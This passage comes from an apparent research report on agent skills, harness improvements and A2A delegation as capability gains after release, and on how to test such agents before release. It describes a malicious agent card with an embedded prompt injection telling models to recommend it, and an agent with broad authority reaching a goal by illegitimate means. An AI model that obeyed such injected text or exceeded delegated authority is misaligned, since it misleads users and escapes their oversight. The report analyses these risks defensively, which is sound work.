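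Liang and colleagues also examined cases where a supplied skill made an agent less accurate. In about 60% of them, the skill contained misleading advice, such as recommending the wrong software library. In the other 40%, the agent followed the skill over the user's conflicting instructions, for example by producing the wrong output format. An agent that chooses its own skills has to avoid both problems without knowing in advance which skills are sound.

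### Choosing the right skill is not enough

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, gave agents collections of 5 to 100 skills that always included the correct ones for the task. As the collections grew, the share of opened skills that were correct fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. The success rate hardly changed, rising from 36.4% to 39.3%. They conclude that using the correct skill is neither necessary nor sufficient for success, and that related skills can provide some of the same help.

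Results from the smallest collections support the point about related skills. Agents succeeded 41.7% of the time when the other four or so skills resembled the correct one, compared with 31.8% when the others were random. In collections of 100 skills, this advantage disappeared.

A less favourable explanation for the steady success rate is that the skills helped little at any collection size. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 36% to 39% of the time in this experiment. In the main SkillsBench results, it passed 36.0% of the time with no skills and 60.8% with curated ones. The two studies may differ in their tasks and settings, but Gemini seems to have gained very little from collections that contained the right skills.

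The same study suggests that a skill for a different job might still help because a sensible procedure can carry over from one job to another. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave agents skills distilled from earlier runs, and a language model judged how each skill had affected the work. It attributed 65.7% of cases to a usable procedure, such as an order of steps or a set of checks, and only 4.5% to knowledge the agent had lacked. But agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10% of runs with skills.

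### Tests on newer models

No published study appears to have repeated Liu and colleagues' whole sequence on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest is the October study by Cheng and colleagues, who collected 37,596 public skills in August. They took 23 SkillsBench tasks that each have one curated skill, excluded that skill from the search, and told the agent to use the public skill they gave it.

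| Model and harness | No skill | Most relevant public skill | Public skill chosen by operations | Curated skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 42.0% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 40.6% | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 14.5% | 20.3% | 18.8% |

For the fourth column, a model listed the operations each task required and scored how well each of the top five skills supported them. This method picked the better skill for the laboratory task. However, Cheng and colleagues devised it after seeing that relevance was a poor guide on these same tasks, so it may work less well on other tasks.

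With the most relevant public skill, GPT-5.5 got about 44% of the gain it got from the curated skill, and DeepSeek got about 73%. Both shares are far above the 15% that Claude Opus 4.6 kept in Liu and colleagues' last search. Better models may partly explain this, but the test was also easier because each task needed only one skill, separate software did the searching, and the agent didn't have to decide whether to load anything. The numbers are also small, since GPT-5.5's 5.8-point gain was four extra successes in 69 runs.

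Liang and colleagues report a larger gain with GPT-5.6 Terra. Their software narrows a large library to a set of related skills, and the model then browses these, picks up to ten and writes a plan for the agent. The average score on SkillsBench rose from 46.3% with no skills to 66.7% with this method. The curated skills scored 60.7%, but the margins of error for 66.7% and 60.7% overlap. The plan may also account for some of the improvement.

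In another test, three versions of GPT-5.6 had to pick every skill a task required from a library of 79,141. On average, they succeeded on 38% of tasks when given the whole library and 58% when the software first narrowed it to 10,000 candidates. At their best settings, the three versions scored within two percentage points of one another. Better search software may therefore matter as much as a better model.

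Newer models can still benefit from good skills. *Learning by Doing* (November 2026) gave agents skills compiled from verified records of earlier work. With these skills, GPT-6 Luna's scenario pass rate on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, rose from 50.3% to 72.8% at the lowest effort setting. Scenario pass rate is a stricter measure than the ordinary pass rate. The result shows how much agents might gain from a better search, but not that the model could have found such skills itself.

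### What this means for who approves

The average gain from self-found skills was small in early 2026, which weakens the case for letting agents install them without asking. If a skill adds three points, an agent loses little on a typical task by waiting for approval. The gain could grow, because it depends on search and adaptation, which may both improve with better models and surrounding software. Refinement already gave Claude a worthwhile gain on Terminal-Bench. Refinement also requires the agent to read several candidate skills for each task, which is another reason for it to request approval only before keeping one.

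The low loading rate makes it easier to have a human approve each installation. Claude opened a skill in only one run in six when the library had nothing written for the task, so approval requests at that point would be rare. Refinement makes approval harder because the agent follows text that it wrote itself from several sources, which a person who approved the originals hasn't seen. The reviewer would need to read the rewritten skill before the agent saved it for later use.

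The results also suggest that approving sources could improve agents' performance, apart from any security benefit. With the same search method, Qwen3.5 scored 48.0% in *SkillSeek* when it chose from 192 curated skills and 40.9% when it chose from the public library. However, the curated set had a suitable skill for every task, so a company would see this benefit only if its catalogue covered the work its agents do.

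The effects of skills that agents find themselves vary as much as those of supplied skills, so the average effect is a poor predictor of the effect on any particular dangerous ability. In *SkillFlow*, the skills found by search improved results on 16 of 64 SkillsBench tasks and worsened them on 4.

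## Skills compared with scaffolding improvements as capability gains after release

Even without skills, a released model can complete more tasks with the same weights if its developer, or anyone else who builds software around it, improves the harness, prompts or workflow. Researchers have studied such scaffolding improvements for longer than they have studied skills. If public skills are a similar source of capability gains, experience with scaffolding should help predict their effects, though the comparison holds only in some respects.

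### Expressing a gain as training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways of improving a model after its initial training and sorted them into five kinds:

- Tools: teaching the model to use a web browser or a calculator, for example.
- Prompting: changing the text the model receives, such as by adding a solved example.
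- Scaffolding: programs that structure the model's reasoning or pass work between several copies of it.
- Solution choice: generating many answers and picking one.
- Data: producing better material for fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller scale.

Gains from these methods are hard to compare, because ten points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than ten points on a quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore asked how much more compute (the calculation used to train a model) would have produced the same improvement. They call this the compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

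1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
2. Add the enhancement and measure again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide: CEG = C′ / C.

The paper's estimates of compute-equivalent gain (CEG) come from published results, not new experiments, and those results often give only a minimum. Toolformer, for example, is a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute, so the CEG on those tests is more than 20. The table gives one example of each kind of improvement.

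| Method | CEG | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: Toolformer | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting: asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Scaffolding: the LATS agent | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 |
| Solution choice: a verifier picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |
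| Data: a carefully cleaned scientific dataset | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | about 10% | 1 |

Most of the methods in the review had a CEG above 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues concluded that few organisations could afford the roughly $50 million of compute used to train GPT-4, but many could afford to improve an existing model with an enhancement.

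In this scheme, a text-only skill is a prompting enhancement, and a skill with scripts also supplies tools. Writing a skill requires no access to the model's weights and no training compute, so even more people can do it.

An enhanced model with a large CEG may match a bigger model only on some tasks. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, had a CEG above 3,900 for following instructions but no gain on many other language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate and think the figures are informative mainly as a group.

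### One model, two harnesses

A model's score can depend heavily on its harness. ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

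ARC Prize's *Results* lists the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on 17 November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model got this score with the adapter and scored 70.3% in the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% in the standard harness.

Even the ranking of the models depends on the harness. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% in the standard harness. On ARC Prize's list, it scores 97.7%, presumably with an adapter, and ranks behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

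The scaffolding methods of 2023 often improved performance but cost much more to run, whereas the adapter saved money. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it. The adapter also helped more than extra reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort.

These gaps probably overstate how much scaffolding adds to a model in ordinary use. The standard harness withholds features that OpenAI designed its models to work with, so the adapter partly removes a handicap. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a way to compare developers' models on equal terms. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on launch day, so that gap was already known at release.

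GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, is a better example of uplift after release. ARC Prize's list dates its score of 7.8% to 9 July 2026. The Decoder reported that the model lost its reasoning after every action in the official harness. Twenty days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing old context had tripled the result. The low scores had puzzled even OpenAI, which knew that the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. This suggests that a low score in one harness is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

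People other than a model's developer can also find gains from better scaffolding after release. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports a score of 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5. The same model scored 30.16% on ARC Prize's own leaderboard. The two scores may not cover the same games, so the true gain could be smaller.

### A weaker model with skills against a stronger one without

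SkillsBench allows a similar comparison for skills. In the OpenHands harness, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 26.9% of the time without skills and 50.1% with them. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 45.7% of the time without skills. DeepSeek's 23.2-point gain from skills was therefore larger than Claude's 18.8-point lead when neither model had them.

That doesn't make DeepSeek with skills as capable as Claude. The 4.4-point difference amounts to about 11 successes in 261 attempts and could be chance. The skills were also deliberately matched to the tasks. On a task that none of them covers, DeepSeek would perform at its ordinary level and Claude would keep its advantage. Claude can also use skills. With them, it passed 54.1% of the time and was ahead again, though only by 4 points.

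It would be tempting to turn the result into a CEG, by dividing the compute that went into Claude by the compute that went into DeepSeek. But the CEG assumes that both models come from one family, where more compute reliably means better performance. Models from different developers also differ in their data and methods. Comparisons within a family come closer to what Davidson and colleagues did. The results that Li and colleagues give for OpenHands include five:

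| Smaller or older model | Without skills | With skills | Larger or newer model, without skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.5% | 47.2% | Opus 4.8: 45.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | M3: 29.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.5% | 44.7% | V4 Pro: 26.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.9% | 41.4% | GPT-5.5: 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 33.8% |

Skills took Claude Sonnet and MiniMax M2.7 past the stronger model in their families, but weren't enough for GPT-5.4 Mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to do the same. The DeepSeek row is uninformative because V4 Flash did as well as V4 Pro before either had any skills. Good skills on suitable tasks can help about as much as moving to a stronger model in the same family, but not dependably. Skills that agents find for themselves would probably help much less, given the small gains described earlier.

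### Point by point

| | Scaffolding improvements | Public skills |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes them | Developers, harness makers, researchers and hobbyists, usually with programming skill | Anyone who can write instructions |
| How many there are | A modest number of widely used harnesses, each with many settings | Probably one to two million distinct skills by mid-2026 |
| How fast they reach an agent | With the next update or change of settings | In the middle of a task, if the agent can search |
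| Breadth | Often every long task the harness runs | One kind of task each, but a registry covers many kinds |
| Whether gains stack | Often, with effort | With a good harness, yes; with one another, not reliably |
| Whether the model's developer can see them | Its own, fully; other people's, in part | Anyone can read them, but nobody can tell in advance which an agent will use |
| Whether they carry over to the next model | General features do; workarounds may stop mattering | The file does, but its effect may change |
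| Whether anyone can withdraw them | A company can switch off a feature it hosts, but can't recall published code | A registry can delist a skill, but copies remain |

Scaffolding also attracts many outside contributors. Faisal counts 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries in the two ARC Prize contests of 2026, although some teams trained models as well as building software around them. All the winning solutions are open source. Skills differ from scaffolding less in how many people contribute than in what contributors have to know. A nurse or an accountant can write down a procedure that no harness engineer would have thought of.

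For predicting an agent's abilities, the most important difference between scaffolding improvements and skills is breadth. A scaffolding feature that preserves reasoning between steps should help with most long tasks, so a tester who runs the improved harness on a reasonable sample of them will probably notice the gain. A skill for one laboratory instrument leaves all other results unchanged. A tester would detect its effect only by testing the agent on that instrument with the skill installed, and there are too many skills to try them all. However, a broad improvement affects every dangerous task at once, while most skills are irrelevant to dangerous tasks.

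Gains from scaffolding can build on one another. Davidson and colleagues found a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 67 in mathematics for fine-tuning on cleaned data, and above 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks when the model also produced many solutions and submitted the most common answer. Both figures are minimums, so they don't show how much the voting added. Voting also made the model at least 64 times as expensive to run. Davidson and colleagues left open how much improvement such methods could provide in total.

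*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows the same pattern in a contest system built on an open-source model. On ARC-AGI-3, its agents tested guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions. They saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files that outlasted the context window. Frieder also compressed the model to fit limited hardware and used further training for one of the chosen entries in each contest. The best ARC-AGI-3 entry scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, running offline on a single graphics card. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

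Skills and harnesses can also reinforce each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 33.8% of SkillsBench attempts in OpenHands without skills. Moving it to Gemini CLI, Google's own harness, added 2.2 points, and giving it skills in OpenHands added 19. With both changes it reached 60.8%, more than the 55% expected from adding the two gains. GPT-5.5 gained 3.9 points more from skills in Codex than in OpenHands, although the built-in skills in OpenHands may explain part of these differences. Skills combine less well with one another. Li and colleagues found that focused sets of at most three modules did better than larger ones.

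A developer that runs its model on its own servers could see a skill when an agent loads it, because the skill's text enters the model's context. By then the agent is already using the skill, and privacy commitments may prevent the developer from reading it. If people download the model and run it themselves, the developer sees neither the skills nor the harness.

Skills and scaffolding improvements may not carry over to new models. Skills are files, so a person can give an old skill to a new model on the day of the model's release. But the old skill may no longer help, because a skill's effects vary so much between models.

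Whether an improvement can be withdrawn depends mainly on where it runs. OpenAI preserves reasoning between requests on its own servers, so it could turn this off for every user at once, but nobody can withdraw a harness from everyone who has downloaded it.

### Effects on safety scores

A harness can also change how safely a model behaves, or at least how safe it appears. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks: social bias, truthfulness, refusing harmless requests, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers.

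Two of the scaffolds each lowered the pooled safety score by only 0.8 points. One had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and the other used several cooperating agents. The third, map-reduce, lowered the score by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, gives the parts to separate copies of the model and combines their answers.

Much of the drop in scores under map-reduce seems to come from the way it split up multiple-choice questions. It usually left out the answer options, so the copies of the model answered open questions and a final step turned their replies into a choice. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions, without any scaffold, could change scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because a program scored one format and a model judged the other. The lower score therefore doesn't show that map-reduce makes a model more dangerous.

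The averages also hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that safety has to be tested in each configuration. But the benchmarks didn't measure capability, so the study can't show whether scaffolds that make agents more capable also make them more dangerous. There is more direct evidence for skills. In the tests described earlier, harmless skills raised the rate of unsafe actions when users made harmful requests.

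### Whether stronger models will need skills less

Public skills may provide only temporary uplift, because they are text on the open web and developers can train the next model on them or on the same expert knowledge. This has already happened with step-by-step prompting. In 2023 users applied it themselves, with a CEG above 9, and developers now train models to reason before they answer. Models can also write their own scripts instead of installing someone else's. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote a maze solver for one game, then added modules for combat and moving patrols as it encountered them.

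If this view is right, stronger models should gain less from the same skills. Li and colleagues ran 15 models in OpenHands, and grouping them by their pass rate without skills gives these averages:

| Pass rate without skills | Models | Average gain (points) | Average normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40% | 4 | 10.6 | 19.8% |
| 25% to 35% | 8 | 19.3 | 27.9% |
| Below 25% | 3 | 13.2 | 16.6% |

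The strongest models gained less than those in the middle, even as a share of the improvement still available to them. The weakest models also gained less than the middle group, mainly because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained only 4.1 points. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues noticed in 2023 that many enhancements began to work only once models were large enough. Skills apparently help most when a model is capable enough to follow a procedure but doesn't already know it.

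Luck alone would produce some of the drop in the top group, because a model that happens to do well in its runs without skills lands in a higher group and also shows a smaller gain. The harness also affects the size of the gain. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both in the top group, gained 19.7 and 18.2 points in their developers' own harnesses, about as much as the middle group gained in OpenHands. GPT-6 Luna's normalised gain of 20%, mentioned earlier, is close to the top group's average, although that study scored the tasks differently.

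The evidence fits a modest decline in what skills add as models improve, but doesn't suggest that the gain will soon disappear. Training can't replace every skill, because a skill can explain a file format or software library that didn't exist when the model's training ended, or a convention that only one company uses. New models will mostly absorb older, widely known procedures, and people will keep writing skills for whatever the models lack.

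If models learned in training what skills now provide, installing skills would add less capability after release, but risk would not necessarily fall. A model that has learned a dangerous procedure can carry it out with no skill installed. The advantage for the developer is that the model it tests before release already has the ability.

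## Handing work to remote agents instead of installing skills

An agent can gain an ability after release without a new skill or a better harness. It can find a remote agent run by someone else and hand over the task. The user's agent installs nothing and gets back a finished result instead of instructions for producing one.

Google announced the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, an open standard for handing work to remote agents, in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. According to Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026), the stable version in November 2026 was 1.0.1. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) explains that MCP covers how an agent uses a tool, while A2A covers how one agent delegates work to another.

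### One task under A2A

Suppose the agent in the overnight example finds no skill for the laboratory's old file format but has information about a company that runs a conversion agent. The researcher's agent, called the client in the protocol, would proceed as follows.

1. It downloads the remote agent's card, a file that describes the agent. The usual address is the company's domain followed by `/.well-known/agent-card.json`.
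2. It reads the card, which gives the agent's name, description, web addresses and login methods. The card also lists the agent's skills, each with a description, example requests and accepted file formats.
3. It logs in, if the card requires that. The options include an API key (a secret code that identifies the customer) and OAuth, the system behind "Sign in with Google" buttons.
4. It sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data.
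5. The remote agent either answers at once or opens a task with its own ID number, which the client can follow.
6. The remote agent returns its results as artifacts, in this case the converted files.

A skill on an agent card is an advertised service, not a folder of instructions. The client can see from the card that the company converts instrument files, but not how. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes it a guiding principle that agents can work together without sharing their plans or tools. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) points out that this suits companies that want to cooperate but keep their methods private.

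A remote agent can supply a longer card with additional skills after login, so someone who reviewed the public card may have seen only part of what the agent offers.

A task is submitted or working until it ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. It can also pause as `INPUT_REQUIRED` when the remote agent needs more information, or as `AUTH_REQUIRED` when it needs authorization. The client can ask the remote agent to cancel a task, but the specification doesn't guarantee that the work will stop.

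### Finding a remote agent

The protocol fixes where a card sits on a company's website, but a client still has to know which company to try. A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery* suggests using a registry or giving the client the address in advance. The specification doesn't define a standard way to search a registry, so each registry can work differently. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft internet standard, also covers agents that search when they discover a need partway through a task. Those searches are the most relevant to this report because nobody has chosen the remote agent beforehand.

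Several projects propose ways for agents to find one another by name, though these proposals aren't evidence that many agents do. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* describes using DNS, the system that translates web addresses into network locations. A client looking for Acme's support agent would look up `_agent.acme.com` to learn where to connect and which protocol to use, then read the agent's card. The Agent Name Service, proposed in 2025, would add certificates that prove who controls a name. NANDA, which began at MIT, proposes an index that links an agent's name to a signed description of the agent. AGNTCY, a Linux Foundation project, combines a directory of agents with a system for verifying their identity.

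ERC-8004 is a standard for agent registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It has separate registries for identities, customer feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found no registry of independent checks in live use on the blockchains it studied. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reports that many registered agents were placeholders, and calls early adoption "registration-heavy but operationally shallow".

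### How much people use A2A

A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), from the protocol's backers, reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol and that it is used in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built support for it into their cloud services.

Public agent cards are rare. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards, about one per 116,000 domains. Their search would have missed cards on companies' internal networks, and probably those on subdomains.

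APIs.io, a directory of web services, found more cards by checking the companies it already lists. Its *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* showed 421 providers advertising 2,667 skills in September 2026. Many sell small services to other agents. One charges per request for European company records, and another converts file formats and does similar jobs from $0.001 each. APIs.io's finding that only 258 of the cards follow version 1.0.0 of the protocol is unreliable, because it marks cards down for using `supportedInterfaces`, a field that version requires. It seems to be checking against an older version.

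The developer Dougherty (2026) writes in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* that A2A "continues to have low usage" and that even advanced multi-agent systems still run on a single machine. Both accounts could be right if companies mostly use A2A between their own agents. An engineer at Eon, a cloud data company, gives a detailed account of one such use in Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, where A2A connects the company's assistant to three of its own specialist agents. There is little public evidence so far that agents regularly find strangers' agents and give them work.

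### Choosing a remote agent

In *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) tested how well search methods pick capable agents from their descriptions. They collected 9,759 agents from the GPT Store, Google Cloud Marketplace and the AgentAI platform, and wrote 2,952 concrete requests. For each request, they ran about 20 promising agents, had a language model grade the answers from 1 to 5, and counted a 4 or 5 as success.

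With the best search method, an average of 37.5% of the first five results were agents that had succeeded at the request, compared with 32.4% for keyword search. When the search started from a broad goal instead of a concrete request, the best method's figure fell to 21.2%. The true figures may be higher, because a capable agent that wasn't among the 20 would probably have counted as a failure. Still, the results suggest that an agent's description is a poor guide to what it can do.

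Wu and colleagues got better rankings when they also gave candidates short trial tasks. A client could do the same by sending a remote agent a small sample before the whole job. But each trial sends data to another unknown party and may cost money, whereas a client can test an installed skill on the user's own computer.

The benchmark compares remote agents only with one another, so it doesn't show whether delegation raises the success rate above that of an agent that does the work itself. No published experiment appears to have measured this for remote agents that a client finds on its own. Researchers could adapt Liu and colleagues' design for skills by giving the same agent the same tasks under three conditions: with no remote agents, with a suitable one supplied, and with a directory to search.

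Delegation could help more than self-found skills did in those tests. A remote agent may run a stronger model or have data that the client can't get, such as the company records sold through APIs.io. The client also doesn't have to adapt someone else's instructions, which was a main difficulty with skills. But the client still has to describe the task well and notice if the result is wrong.

### Misleading cards

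A card can influence the client before any work begins, because the client's model reads the card's text when choosing an agent. Two of the researchers' annotators judged the 310 public cards by their wording and labelled 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein, included an instruction to models among ordinary marketing claims, saying that "Einstein should be the top recommendation" for such tools.

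Guirao Aguilera and colleagues then had nine language models screen the cards. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and 14 of the 282 harmless ones, so nearly two in three of the cards it flagged were suspicious or malicious. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 27 of the 28, but also about a quarter of the harmless cards. An agent that rejected every flagged card would therefore lose many more good services with some models than with others.

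This screening covers only the text of a card. A dishonest company can write a modest, accurate-looking description and then misuse the files it receives. A2A also lets a company sign its card, which shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since. Signing is optional, and a signature doesn't show that the card's claims are true.

### Between installing and delegating

Some services combine features of skills and remote agents. skills.md's *Skills for agents* offers more than 200 skills through one connection, for jobs such as making slides or checking code for security flaws. The agent picks a skill and receives its instructions, but the service does the work on remote computers and returns the files with logs and receipts. In the company's example, an agent asks for icons for a finance app and gets back a set of 48.

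Paid or sensitive skills on skills.md pause for approval before they run. Premium skills also show a price first, and the service deducts it when the run starts. Asking at this point has one advantage over asking at installation, because the person can see the job and its cost. But the price doesn't show where the person's data will go, and the pause protects people only if someone has correctly identified which skills are sensitive.

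Agoragentic's skill for buying services from other agents has a similar rule. The agent may preview a match but should proceed only after its owner or the harness has approved the task and a maximum cost. As with find-skills, the rule appears only in the skill's text, so the harness or the payment system would have to enforce it.

Microlink's *Run Skill* is a skill that loads other skills without installing them, as Skyll does. A person who approves it once gives the agent a way to use any public skill.

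### What a person would approve

Rules about installing skills don't cover delegating work to remote agents. Even if a company restricted its agents to one vetted plugin marketplace, an agent could still send a task to a stranger's agent, because that is an ordinary web request. The agent might not need a harness that supports A2A. A2A Protocol's *Meet the A2A CLI* (2026) introduced a command-line program for finding and messaging remote agents, which any agent with permission to run commands and use the internet could operate. Limits on network access would block unknown remote agents, but they wouldn't stop an approved one from passing the work to somebody else.

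Reviewing a remote agent is also harder than reviewing a skill, for the same reason as with the remote servers behind ChatGPT plugins. The company can keep its agent's instructions and model secret, and can change either between calls without changing the agent's card. A good result from one call is therefore weaker evidence about the next than it would be for a skill whose files haven't changed. Approving sources still works to some extent, but the reviewer has to judge the company's record and contract instead of the agent's instructions.

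Delegation is safer than installation in other ways. A remote agent receives only what the client sends, whereas a skill can use all the access the user's agent has. A company can also withdraw a dangerous remote agent from all its customers at once, which nobody can do with a skill. A remote agent's reply could still contain hidden instructions, so the harness should present it to the model as information, not as orders.

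For these reasons, approval would have to cover what the client hands over. In the conversion example, the harness might ask the researcher to approve limits like these invented ones:

| What to approve | Example limit | What the limit can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 sample files first, with patients' names removed | The company keeping or sharing the files |
| Money | $20 in total | Paying for wrong results |
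| Authority | No passwords, and no passing the job to another agent | The company secretly using another agent |

People may be better at judging a request to send files or money to a remote agent than a request to install a skill, since most know which files are private and how much they want to spend. The harness can also enforce a spending limit and control which files leave the computer, even when nobody is watching.

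Authority is harder to limit. The `AUTH_REQUIRED` state lets a remote agent pause and ask for permission, and the request can pass back through several agents to a person. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that A2A doesn't define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY argues for limiting permission to a single task, because an agent with broader authority may use it to reach a legitimate goal by illegitimate means. The remote agent also might not ask, so the client's harness should get approval before it sends anything.

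Eon's engineers found that A2A did not carry the identity of the person who asked the question, which a specialist agent needs to apply that person's access rights. It also didn't carry enough information about sources for a second person to check an answer. Developers can add features to A2A through extensions, but *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) found that none of the four official examples addresses governance.

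The researcher could set the limits in the table before leaving at 7 p.m. The agent would choose ten files whose measurements the laboratory already knows, send them to the conversion agent and compare the results with the known measurements. Even if they matched, it could send the other 1,990 files only if the researcher had approved that in advance. Without that approval, it would have to wait until morning, just as it would for permission to install a skill.

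## Testing an agent before release when its toolset can grow

Approval rules govern what an agent may add after its release, but by then the model's developer has already judged the model safe enough to offer, based largely on a pre-deployment assessment. In that assessment, testers try to find out, for example, how much the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. If agents can acquire new skills every day, the developer has to allow for skills the testers never saw.

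### What a release test measures

For any one task, a release test measures a pass rate with a particular harness and a fixed set of skills, often none:

tested capability = P(model, H₀, S₀)

Here H₀ is the testers' harness and S₀ is their set of skills. The risk depends on what people can get from the model later:

available capability at time t = the highest P(model, H, S) for any harness H and set of skills S that exist at time t

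As long as the old harnesses and skills remain available, this maximum cannot fall, and each new skill may raise it by giving people another option. Most users get less than the maximum because their agents have to find and load the right skills. But someone with a harmful aim can try many combinations and keep the one that works.

### Why nobody can test every combination

The library that Liu and colleagues built for their search experiments held 34,198 skills. The number of possible pairs is:

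34,198 × 34,197 / 2 = 584,734,503

Testers can't run an agent on all 585 million pairs of skills. In the *SkillSeek* experiments described earlier, a task without skills cost about $0.31 to run. At that price, trying one task once with every pair would cost about $180 million. There are also about 6.7 trillion possible sets of three skills.

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of skills. *SkillReason* (2026), a later study of skill search, used a pool of 61,228 skills. That is 1.8 times as many skills as Liu and colleagues had, but 3.2 times as many pairs (1.87 billion). The largest pairwise analysis so far, in *When Safe Skills Collide*, covered 1,520 skills, or about 1.15 million pairs. It worked out what each pair could do together, which takes much less computation than having an agent attempt tasks with the pair.

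Testing each skill separately is more realistic. One attempt at one task with each of the 34,198 skills would cost about $10,500, but three attempts at each of 100 dangerous tasks would raise that to about $3.2 million. There are at least a million distinct public skills, so testing all of them would cost even more.

Testing a random sample of skills doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose only three skills in the library would make an agent much better at a particular dangerous task. A random sample of 300 would have less than a 3% chance of including any of them. Testers therefore have to look for relevant skills, as a user or an attacker would.

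### Testing with public skills included

One response is to let the agent use public skills during the test. Many people already run agents with public skills, so a test without them measures a different product from the one those people use. Letting the agent search for skills also saves testers from guessing which ones matter.

A developer could make such a test repeatable by copying a registry on a stated date and letting the agent search only the copy. Liu and colleagues did this for ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.8 points higher on Terminal-Bench with skills, a gain that a developer would have missed by testing the agent only without them.

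Liu and colleagues left out skills without permissive licences. A safety test would have to include them, because an attacker would ignore licences. The testers would also have to save any web pages and programs that the skills download. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026), a guide to writing skills, warns that content a skill fetches can change after someone has decided to trust the skill. If the testers save only the SKILL.md files, the agent may follow different instructions the next time they run the test.

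Testers also need comparison runs to find out which changes the skills caused. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) describes paired runs that withhold one skill and keep the others the same. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026), which proposes that registries admit only skills with proven benefits, adds a placebo skill as a control. The placebo changed some results from fail to pass and others from pass to fail, and the researchers allowed for a rate of 10% in each direction. Without a placebo, testers could mistake such changes for improvements caused by the skill, or miss a small real effect.

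The main weakness of a registry copy is that it goes out of date. ClawHub roughly doubled in size between March and July 2026. A low score may also reflect a poor search, and a better search tool could raise it without anyone publishing a new skill. The test therefore gives a good estimate of what a typical user could get when the registry was copied, but a poor one of what a determined person could get a year later.

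### Testing hard and adding a safety margin

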